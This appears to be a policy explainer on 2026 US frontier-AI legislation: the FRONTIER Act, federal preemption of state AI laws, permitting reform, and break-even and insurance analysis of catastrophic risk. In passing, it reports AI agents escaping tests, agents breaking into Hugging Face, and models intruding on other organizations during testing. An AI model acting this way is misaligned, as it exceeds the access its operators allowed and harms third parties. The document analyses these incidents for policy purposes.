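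Republican votes will still matter. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat voted to override, that would still require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

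### Can disclosure prevent harm?

A company can accurately describe a danger and still release the model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has strong tools for responding to an imminent catastrophe or violations of paperwork rules, but weaker ones for making a company fix a serious flaw promptly.

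The audits may also be less informative than they sound. Khan criticized OpenAI's proposal for lacking agreed evaluation methods, and the FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a license, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about Heron. Fathom sees this as an advantage because competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. But competition rewards the better verifier only if someone can tell which is better, and catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier might go years without an obvious failure.

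Supporters of disclosure can reply that officials need evidence before acting. An audit showing that Halden ignored its own framework would help the attorney general win a penalty. A verifier's findings would help the Secretary justify an emergency order in court. If five developers each reported that an agent had escaped from a test, officials could look for a common cause that no single company would see. Those reports would also give Congress better grounds for a stricter law.

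This reply works best for failures that happen on a small scale first, as the agents' break-ins did in 2026. It is much weaker for a model that helps someone make a contagious pathogen, because the first reported incident might be the catastrophe. Testing before release protects better against that danger if the tests can detect it and someone has the power to act on the results.

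## Why do policymakers want powerful models to be easier to build, and how would they do it?

Supporters of faster AI development argue that the United States has to stay ahead of China, that AI will make the economy grow, and that the country needs strong models to defend itself. They have pursued laws that would speed up permits for power plants and data centers and replace state AI laws with a single national standard. President Trump signed a permitting bill on December 3, 2026. Congress had not agreed on a national standard by then, and the Democrats who were willing to negotiate one wanted federal safety duties in return.

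### Staying ahead of China

American law can't bind developers in China. If the United States paused AI development for a year and China did not, a dangerous model might still appear almost as soon, and a rival government could have it first. That government might use it to break into American networks or gain a military advantage, and Washington would have no say in how carefully anyone had tested it.

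When reporters asked Trump on September 10, 2026, whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. He worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win, and he estimated its lead over China at about a year. David Sacks, his former AI czar, has warned that virtually any guardrails would concentrate power in a few large AI companies and give China a chance to overtake the United States. Sacks also thinks existing liability law gives companies enough reason to limit harm.

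Liability works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model caused $1 trillion in damage, a developer worth $100 billion could cover at most a tenth of it. The developer would therefore have less reason to prevent such a disaster than the people who would suffer from it.

A lead over China also doesn't protect Americans from accidents at home. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations during tests. If an American model caused another $10 billion attack like NotPetya, the losses would be the same whether Chinese models were a month or a year behind. A lead could make an accident worse, because the leading country faces each new danger before anyone has learned to defend against it.

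Trump's estimate of the lead is also hard to check. British testers found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. Their result suggests some leads may be shorter than a year, though they measured a single skill and did not compare countries.

Some safety rules would reduce the US lead over China much more than others. Incident reports would have almost no effect. A 30-day review would delay each model by a month, shrinking a one-year lead to about eleven months, but the delays need not add up, because a company can train its next model during the review. A six-month halt to training would shorten the lead by about six months if China kept training. Rules that protect a model's weights from theft could preserve the lead, since a thief who copied the weights could close the gap in a day. The argument that safety rules would help China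 catch up is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weak against reporting and security rules.

### Growth and national defense

Trump and business groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argue that making powerful models easier to build would help the economy grow by raising productivity. If AI lets an accountant or an engineer do more in an hour, the economy produces more with the same number of workers, and better models should increase that gain. Rules that delay a model also delay the gain from using it.

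Some of the evidence concerns rules that don't target catastrophic risk. The Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt with discrimination by algorithms, would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it was due to take effect, so nobody can compare the projection with what happened. Rules on catastrophic risk affect far fewer businesses. A dentist who uses AI to schedule appointments would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, but might pay a little more if developers passed on their costs.

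Growth also depends on public consent. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in November. A serious accident could lead to much harsher restrictions than the ones developers now oppose.

Advocates of the defense argument want American forces and network defenders to have better models than their adversaries do, because a model that finds a flaw in a power company's software helps whoever has it first. In a June memorandum on national security, Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster for similar reasons. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress from several organizations, called the growing differences between state AI laws a threat to national security.

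The military's need for strong models is a good reason to build them and give defenders early access, but not to skip safety work, because a model that ignores the limits its operators set is also dangerous to the forces that use it. Officials can treat military and public access separately. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order could restrict a model for particular groups of users or purposes, so the Secretary of Commerce could keep a model off the public market while letting the armed forces and selected security teams continue to use it.

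### Calls for a slower pace

Two days after Trump's remarks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry needed to slow down because of "serious" risks. He called for global coordination and for regulation of every American frontier company, including those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The same week, OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that his company was considering slowing development and hoped its rivals would too, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Straits Times. An Anthropic researcher also resigned over fears of existential risk.

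Amodei wants regulation because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. A leading lab typically goes 49 days between releases, so a developer that stopped for three months would fall almost two releases behind. Each company might refuse to slow down first even if it would prefer that everyone did. American regulation could solve this problem among American companies but not between the United States and China, so Amodei also wants international coordination.

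These executives know their systems better than outsiders do, and they were asking for limits on their own products. But those limits could also benefit their companies. A large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a startup can, as Sacks points out, and a slower pace could protect a company that is already ahead. The resignation is harder to explain by commercial motives, but one person's fear is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. These warnings are a good reason to examine the evidence from inside the companies, but not a substitute for it.

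### Faster permits for power and data centers

A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and a developer may wait years for a new power plant or transmission line. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, is meant to shorten that wait. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews*. Trump signed it two days later.

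The law amends several major environmental statutes, including those that protect clean water and endangered species. It sets deadlines for federal reviews of projects and narrows some of those reviews. It also shortens the time for filing environmental lawsuits, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to stop construction (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). A company that wants to build a gas plant and a transmission line for a new data center should get a decision sooner, and an opponent who waits too long to sue could lose the chance.

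New data centers will need a plan to pay for the extra electricity they require or to build their own supply. The law also lets states add requirements on the rates data centers pay. These provisions respond to fears that households will pay for the AI industry's power.

The administration says the law could lead to $1.5 trillion in energy investment. Trump contrasted American delays with the 11 nuclear plants he said China had opened in four years. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the law could add up to half a percentage point to annual growth, but Neenan notes that past growth estimates for other policies have not come true. The council's estimate also covers energy and infrastructure in general, so only part of any gain would come from AI.

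Labor unions, the clean energy industry and fossil fuel groups supported the law, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Several House Democrats warned that it would speed up data center development on federal land and severely limit public input. States can still slow construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised to halt all data center approvals until the state legislature passes protections for local communities.

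Faster permits can be compatible with strict safety rules, because a company can get its power plant approved quickly and still have to test its models. But cheaper and more plentiful computing power would probably lead companies to build more frontier models, and to build them sooner. If Congress made testing mandatory, CAISI would have more models to examine with the same staff.

### Attempts to remove state AI laws

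Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would make models easier to build by giving developers fewer rules to follow. In 2025, House Republicans tried to ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), the House version exempted criminal laws, but a nearly identical Senate version from Texas Republican Ted Cruz did not.

After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. His revision referred to $500 million in new funding, but the think tank argued that the revision probably put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk. A state that wanted to keep its AI law might have had to give up money for rural internet. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* opposed a ten-year ban because Congress would replace the state laws "with nothing". On July 1, 2025, the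 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

In November 2025, Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters hoped to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but Republican leaders left it out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The administration then tried several methods that did not need a vote in Congress.

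Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create a team whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. Only a judge could strike down a law, however. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

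The administration also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). On February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill, and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force. The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

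The White House's March 20 legislative framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws broadly and regulate lightly through existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a draft bill that would preempt some state rules but let states give more protection than the federal law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) warned companies not to assume they could drop their state compliance programs if the bill passed.

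In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that relies on implied preemption. Under this doctrine, a state law is invalid where it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress never said it was overriding state law. The FTC's proposal applied the doctrine to laws like Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado had already rewritten. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC can't preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and judges are free to disagree.

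None of these measures displaced a state law by itself. The letter may have helped defeat HB 286, and Colorado rewrote its law while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. But political pressure has to succeed state by state, and a later administration could reverse course, so developers who want a lasting national standard need an act of Congress.

### Would preemption save $600 billion?

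The most widely cited estimate of preemption's benefits comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). This trade group lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from higher tax revenue.

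For the contracts, CCIA starts with $1.3 trillion in federal spending on professional services over ten years. It puts the productivity gain for workers who use AI at 15 percent and assumes that one set of rules would increase adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent gain, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. CCIA gives no evidence for the 20 percent. It also assumes that contractors would pass all of the savings on to the government.

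The tax estimate has a more serious problem, because CCIA's table credits preemption with the entire economic gain forecast from AI. CCIA takes a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035, spreads the gain over the decade, and counts 17.3 percent of the extra output as federal revenue. But the forecast, as CCIA quotes it, describes the effect of AI, not of preemption. Crediting the whole gain to preemption would be correct only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force.

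In its text, CCIA makes the weaker claim that without preemption, adoption would "likely slow significantly" and most of the benefits would arrive after 2035. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the growth, the extra tax revenue would be $56 billion. Adding the full $39 billion for contracts would bring the total to $95 billion, less than a sixth of the published figure.

The estimate also changed a great deal in six months. In May, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion, assuming $1.2 trillion in extra output over the decade. The output figures in the group's November table add up to about $3.2 trillion. Most of the increase came from choosing a more optimistic path for AI, not from new evidence about the cost of state laws.

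CCIA reasonably argues that fifty conflicting sets of rules would cost more than one, and that small companies would find them hardest to follow. But its estimate covers every kind of state AI law, including the 131 it counted in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would displace only a few obligations concerning catastrophic risk, so its supporters can't claim the $600 billion as a benefit of their bill. The estimate also leaves out any harm the state laws would have prevented.

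### Safety duties in return for one standard

The 99-to-1 vote showed that preemption could not pass the Senate with nothing in return. LawAI, a research institute, concluded that any new ban would probably need to come with substantive federal AI policy. It saw an opportunity for people who had long wanted such a policy, because Republicans now had a reason to bargain. Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat willing to join him, according to LawAI, before he and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act draft in June.

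Catastrophic risk suited this bargain because the duties would affect only a few companies, some of which already had to publish safety frameworks under California law. Republicans who disliked regulation could support the duties as national security measures. The harms also cross state lines, so even some defenders of state power accept a federal role. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, said at a panel on December 1 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks while states keep control of issues such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

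The public would gain little from a federal duty that merely repeated a state one. The emergency orders would add more, because a single state would struggle to stop a model nationwide. Developers would avoid today's state laws and stricter ones that states might pass after a serious incident. Avoiding those future laws could matter more to them than relief from current paperwork.

Neither side was fully satisfied with the June draft. The industry group NetChoice supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum. Both halves of the deal would also have ended after three years, including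 the freeze on state laws and CAISI's authority, on which the draft's system of licensed auditors depended.

### What would survive of Utah's bill?

HB 286 shows how the main proposals differ. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use. Whistleblowers could have sued. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back, and the table is based on the assumption that Utah enacts it.

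| Utah requirement | Three-year freeze (June draft) | Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act | Trahan's floor (November outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Blocked for three years | Blocked | Survives if stronger than the federal duty |
| Incident reports within 15 days | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked | Unclear |
| Child protection plan | Probably survives | Survives | Probably survives |
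| Whistleblowers' right to sue | Probably blocked for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |

The draft would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models while leaving laws on their use or deployment in place. Safety plans concern development, but Utah could probably keep its child protection plans because they concern chatbots that people already use. Some incidents happen after release, so Utah could also argue that it was regulating deployment. However, Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their whistleblower standards, which suggests the sponsors meant to replace such laws as a whole.

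Section 9(b) is narrower but has no end date. It bars "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. Utah's safety plan and incident reports fall within these areas. The bill expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from harm. A whistleblower's right to sue is neither a disclosure by the developer nor an audit. California could also keep its law requiring summaries of training data, which the June draft would have frozen, unless a court decided that the summaries concern catastrophic risk.

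The word "new" could cause a dispute. California might argue that the obligations in its 2025 frontier law aren't new, because the law was in force before the federal act. But section 9(b) also forbids states to "enforce" covered laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists California's law among the laws it targets.

Section 9(b) could also leave a gap, because its bar on state incident reporting covers any "AI model", while the federal duty to report starts at 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, if thieves stole a small model that was unusually good at designing viruses, its developer would not have to tell the federal government, and Utah could not pass a law aimed at AI developers that required a report.

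Trahan's outline of November 19 would turn section 9(b) into floor preemption, which overrides only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Her office has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the new version keeps the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, Utah's 15-day deadline would look weaker. But Utah could argue that a report to its own officials, even a later one, adds protection. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

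Under a federal floor, a company could still face fifty sets of rules. It could often satisfy all of them by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 24 hours if one state required it. Following the strictest rule doesn't work when rules conflict. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave an example from online safety, where companies may have to verify users' ages but can't freely collect or keep the information needed to do so. Butler thinks courts can resolve such conflicts under existing law, and that a strong enough federal standard would give states less reason to add their own.

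The length of a freeze matters because AI changes quickly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December panel. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the draft's freeze. Their objection is stronger against section 9(b), which would last until Congress changed it. A floor would avoid the problem because states could respond to a new danger without waiting for Washington, but developers would lose much of the uniformity they want in return for accepting federal duties.

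Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any law would be comprehensive. States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Fiefia, who defeated an incumbent from his own party in a June primary, will return to Utah's legislature as a senator.

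## How can a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against the gains from building faster?

Federal economists judge a safety rule by comparing its costs with the losses it would probably prevent. For catastrophic AI risk, that comparison requires probabilities that nobody can measure. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. The result depends mainly on how much a rule reduces the chance of the largest disasters and how long it delays new models, and much less on the cost of paperwork.

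### Putting deaths and damage on one scale

To find the expected loss from several harms, analysts multiply each one's probability by its size and add the results. Suppose a country faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 billion cyberattack and a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion pandemic. The expected loss is $100 million from the cyberattack plus $1 billion from the pandemic, or $1.1 billion a year. The pandemic is one-tenth as likely as the cyberattack but accounts for more than 90 percent of the total.

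Agencies compare deaths with economic gains by using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of death this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This is the current value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million.

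At $14.2 million each, 50 deaths come to about $0.7 billion, so the FRONTIER Act's casualty threshold is fairly close to its $1 billion property threshold when the casualties are deaths. But the department counts a serious injury as about a tenth of a death, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the casualty threshold with harm valued at less than $80 million.

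In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of air-pollution rules while it considered other methods. It argued that the old estimates conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). That objection is even stronger for AI, because economists have decades of health data on air pollution and none on AI catastrophes.

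### What the White House asks of agencies

Congress can pass a law without weighing its costs and benefits. But the FRONTIER Act would leave many details to regulations, and the Commerce Department would normally have to analyze the costs and benefits of any regulation with an annual effect of $100 million or more. Costs, benefits and transfers of money can each meet that threshold, according to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a Transportation Department guide.

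The White House budget office explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4. The version now in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed the budget office to restore it, which the office did in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes.

A distant disaster counts for less under the 2003 circular than under the 2023 version. Under the 2003 circular, agencies discount future effects at 3 percent and 7 percent a year, while the 2023 version generally used 2 percent. A $1 trillion loss 30 years from now is worth about $550 billion today at 2 percent, $410 billion at 3 percent and $130 billion at 7 percent. The rate matters much less for a disaster that might happen in the next few years. The 2003 circular also focuses on effects within the United States, so deaths that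 a rule prevents abroad add little to its estimated benefits.

Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and to offset the new one's costs. The offset ignores benefits, so a rule that costs $100 million needs $100 million in savings elsewhere even if it would prevent $10 billion in losses. The order exempts regulations on national and homeland security. Officials could probably use that exemption for a rule about AI-assisted weapons, but a rule about how companies hire auditors might be harder to exempt.

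### A break-even example

When an agency can't estimate a rule's benefit, it can use break-even analysis, which works backward from the cost. *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, presents the method as a way for analysts to help officials make what is ultimately a value judgment. For a catastrophe, the analyst divides the rule's yearly cost by the loss the event would cause. The result is the minimum reduction in the event's yearly probability needed for the rule to pay for itself.

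As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule costs developers $100 million a year. If its only benefit is to make a $1 billion disaster less likely, it must cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 10 percentage points to break even, say from 15 percent to 5 percent. For a $1 trillion disaster, a cut of 0.01 percentage points is enough, such as from 0.05 percent to 0.04 percent.

Suppose the rule also delays one new model a year by 30 days, and the model would bring benefits of $50 billion a year. The delay would cost $50 billion × 30/365, or about $4.1 billion. Compliance costs bring the total to about $4.2 billion a year, so to break even the rule must cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion event by about 0.42 percentage points. Preventing one $1 billion event a year would not justify the rule, which costs about four times that much.

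| Assumptions | Yearly cost of the rule | Required cut in the yearly chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, $1 trillion event | $0.1 billion | 0.01 point |
| 30-day delay, $1 trillion event | $4.2 billion | 0.42 point |
| Same, but compliance costs ten times as much | $5.1 billion | 0.51 point |
| Same, but the delay is 90 days | $12.4 billion | 1.24 points |
| Same, but the previous model provides 80 percent of the benefit | $0.9 billion | 0.09 point |
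| Same, but the event costs $100 billion | $4.2 billion | 4.2 points |
| Same, but the event costs $10 trillion | $4.2 billion | 0.04 point |

Once a rule causes delay, raising compliance costs tenfold raises the break-even by only about a fifth, while tripling the delay almost triples it. The size of the catastrophe matters even more. Most customers could also keep using the previous model during the review and would lose only the improvement, which makes a large difference to the break-even.

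A real rule would reduce the chances of several events at once. Suppose it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion event from 20 percent to 15 percent, and of a $1 trillion event from 0.5 percent to 0.4 percent. It would prevent an expected $50 million in losses from the smaller event and $1 billion from the larger one. The rule would easily be worth $100 million in paperwork but not a $4.1 billion delay.

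Break-even analysis doesn't show whether a rule can achieve the required cut. A rule can't reduce a probability by 0.42 percentage points unless the probability starts at 0.42 percent or higher. An official who thinks the yearly chance of a $1 trillion event is 0.1 percent should reject the rule with the 30-day delay even if it would work perfectly. Another who thinks the chance is 2 percent should accept the same rule if it would prevent about a fifth of such events. They disagree about how likely the event is, so better estimates of legal fees would not resolve their disagreement.

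No official estimate of the FRONTIER Act's compliance costs appears to exist. The invented $100 million is enough for five companies to each spend $20 million on work such as writing safety frameworks, running tests and hiring auditors.

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. Without verification, that is about 4 percent of the system's price. The same share of Heron's $170 million training bill would be about $7 million. The comparison is loose, because the Commission was thinking of products such as hiring software, which companies don't test for the ability to help build biological weapons.

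### Why the probabilities are disputed

Regulators usually estimate the chance of an accident from past accidents, but there have been no confirmed AI catastrophes to count. Even if the risk had been constant, three years without a catastrophe would only let us rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly chance above about 63 percent. The risk has probably changed, because the models have changed so much, which means that past years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about the next year.

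*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with new medicines. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so a drug regulator mainly has to find out how often a new drug causes it. For frontier AI, analysts lack a complete list of what could go wrong. They may leave a disaster out of their calculations because nobody has imagined it, which is the same as giving it a probability of zero. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones the "Lucretius problem".

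Expert surveys don't settle how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. The median was 10 percent when the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Many respondents were probably giving rough impressions rather than calculated probabilities.

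The Forecasting Research Institute found a wider gap between groups in a 2022 tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, gave 0.38 percent. The experts knew more about AI, but people who choose to work on a danger may be more inclined to believe in it. The superforecasters had earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, and neither group had a record of predicting events like this one.

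Narrower questions can be more useful to a regulator. In a 2025 study, the same institute asked biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent without advanced AI and 1.5 percent if models could match top virologists at solving laboratory problems. With better safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the median estimate fell to about 0.4 percent.

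These answers imply that the two measures would cut the yearly chance by 1.1 percentage points. With 100,000 deaths valued at $1.4 trillion, the measures would save an expected $16 billion a year. If only 4 percent of the victims were American, roughly the US share of world population, and the government counted only them, the savings would fall to about $0.6 billion a year. That would cover the cost of a good deal of compliance work, but not the cost of delaying a $50 billion model by a month. The probabilities are still opinions, but they at least concern something that a specific policy could change.

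### Paying extra to avoid the worst outcomes

Expected loss gives no extra weight to a disaster from which the country could never recover. Many people would pay extra to avoid one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a limited form of precaution in his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. He rejected the broad principle that governments should block anything that might be dangerous, because blocking it can be dangerous too. For example, if a new AI model would help doctors prevent 10,000 deaths a year, a 30-day delay would result in about 820 more deaths, a loss of $11.7 billion at the value the Transportation Department places on preventing a death. But Sunstein thought it could be worth accepting some loss to avoid an irreversible step while people learn more, as an investor pays for an option.

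Publishing a model's weights is such a step, since a developer can't recall the copies. Suppose that publication would add $10 billion a year in benefits, so a three-month wait costs $2.5 billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a hidden ability that would lead to a $500 billion disaster. If the wait were certain to reveal that ability in time, it would save an expected $5 billion, more than it costs. If it had only an even chance of doing so, the expected saving would be $2.5 billion, equal to the cost. By this reasoning, waiting has no value unless someone runs useful tests in the meantime.

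Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, was more willing to put numbers on catastrophes. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he suggested dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, to see what probability the spending implies. If the main purpose of CAISI's $10 million a year were to prevent a $1 trillion disaster, the implied probability would be 1 in 100,000. An official who believes that CAISI could reduce the yearly chance by much more than that has a good argument for a larger budget. However, the government may have chosen the current amount for unrelated reasons.

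In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman made a stronger argument about climate change, which depends on how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. Suppose the yearly chance of a $1 billion event is 10 percent, and each event ten times larger is ten times less likely. Then each size of event, from $1 billion to $1 trillion, adds the same $100 million to the expected yearly loss. But if each tenfold larger event is only five times less likely, the contributions rise from $100 million to $200 million, $400 million and $800 million. When probabilities fall this slowly, which economists call a fat tail, the contributions keep growing with the size of the event, and the most extreme possibilities dominate the total.

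Weitzman argued that people who know little about a danger should often expect a fat tail, because they can't rule out being badly wrong about how it works. He also assumed that a given loss hurts a society more the poorer it is. Under these assumptions, the amount worth paying to avoid the danger has no limit.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this holds only under special conditions, and that no society would give up almost everything it has to avoid a tiny risk. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the result no longer holds if there is a limit to how bad a loss can be. A society also faces other possible catastrophes, and money it spends on preventing one is unavailable for the rest. Weitzman accepted that a practical analysis would need an upper limit, but argued that the answer would then depend heavily on where the analyst set it.

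The value of a statistical life has a similar problem. At $14.2 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $4.8 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the country produces in a year. A person may pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, but few people could pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death. If an analyst uses the figure anyway, a rule that costs $4.2 billion a year needs to cut the yearly chance of extinction by only about 1 in a million to justify its cost. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes to about 0.005 percent a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100, so the rule would need to remove only 2 percent of that risk.

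This calculation seems to justify almost any safety rule, even though nobody can tell whether a rule lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a million or raises it by the same amount. A delay, for example, might let a less careful developer take the lead. The calculation is a good reason to study extreme risks seriously, but it does little to support a particular rule without separate evidence that the rule reduces those risks.

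### What insurers can and can't price

An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so its prices might be better evidence of risk than a survey. Insurers can also reduce harm by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. But insurance can make customers less careful, since someone else will pay for their mistakes. Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance could still make frontier developers safer overall, particularly by reducing the risk of catastrophes that a company couldn't pay for.

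Prices for AI risk are currently hard to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that neither mention the risk nor charge for it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. The report has contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, and its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger AI insurance market.

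Rapid change is one obstacle to pricing AI risk from past claims, as insurers usually price risks. The length of task that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, an agent could do tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely more on tests of the AI systems themselves, as some cyber insurers test a customer's defenses.

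Losses can also arrive together. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim, for an expected total of $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $200 million. If every customer relies on the same model, and a flaw that causes one claim causes them all, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

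Some losses are too large for any private insurer. If five developers each put $2 billion into a shared fund, it could cover 1 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Insurers also set prices based on losses only up to the policy's limit. If that limit is $5 billion, the insurer pays the same amount whether an accident costs $5 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to consider the much greater harm to everyone else.

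Trout wants a law requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer they own jointly. Such an insurer would have the money and incentive to study a few companies closely. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that only it owns, because the risk would then stay within the company. Trout and colleagues also suggest government backstops for the largest disasters. A backstop would help victims, but it would weaken developers' incentive to be careful unless the government charged them for it.

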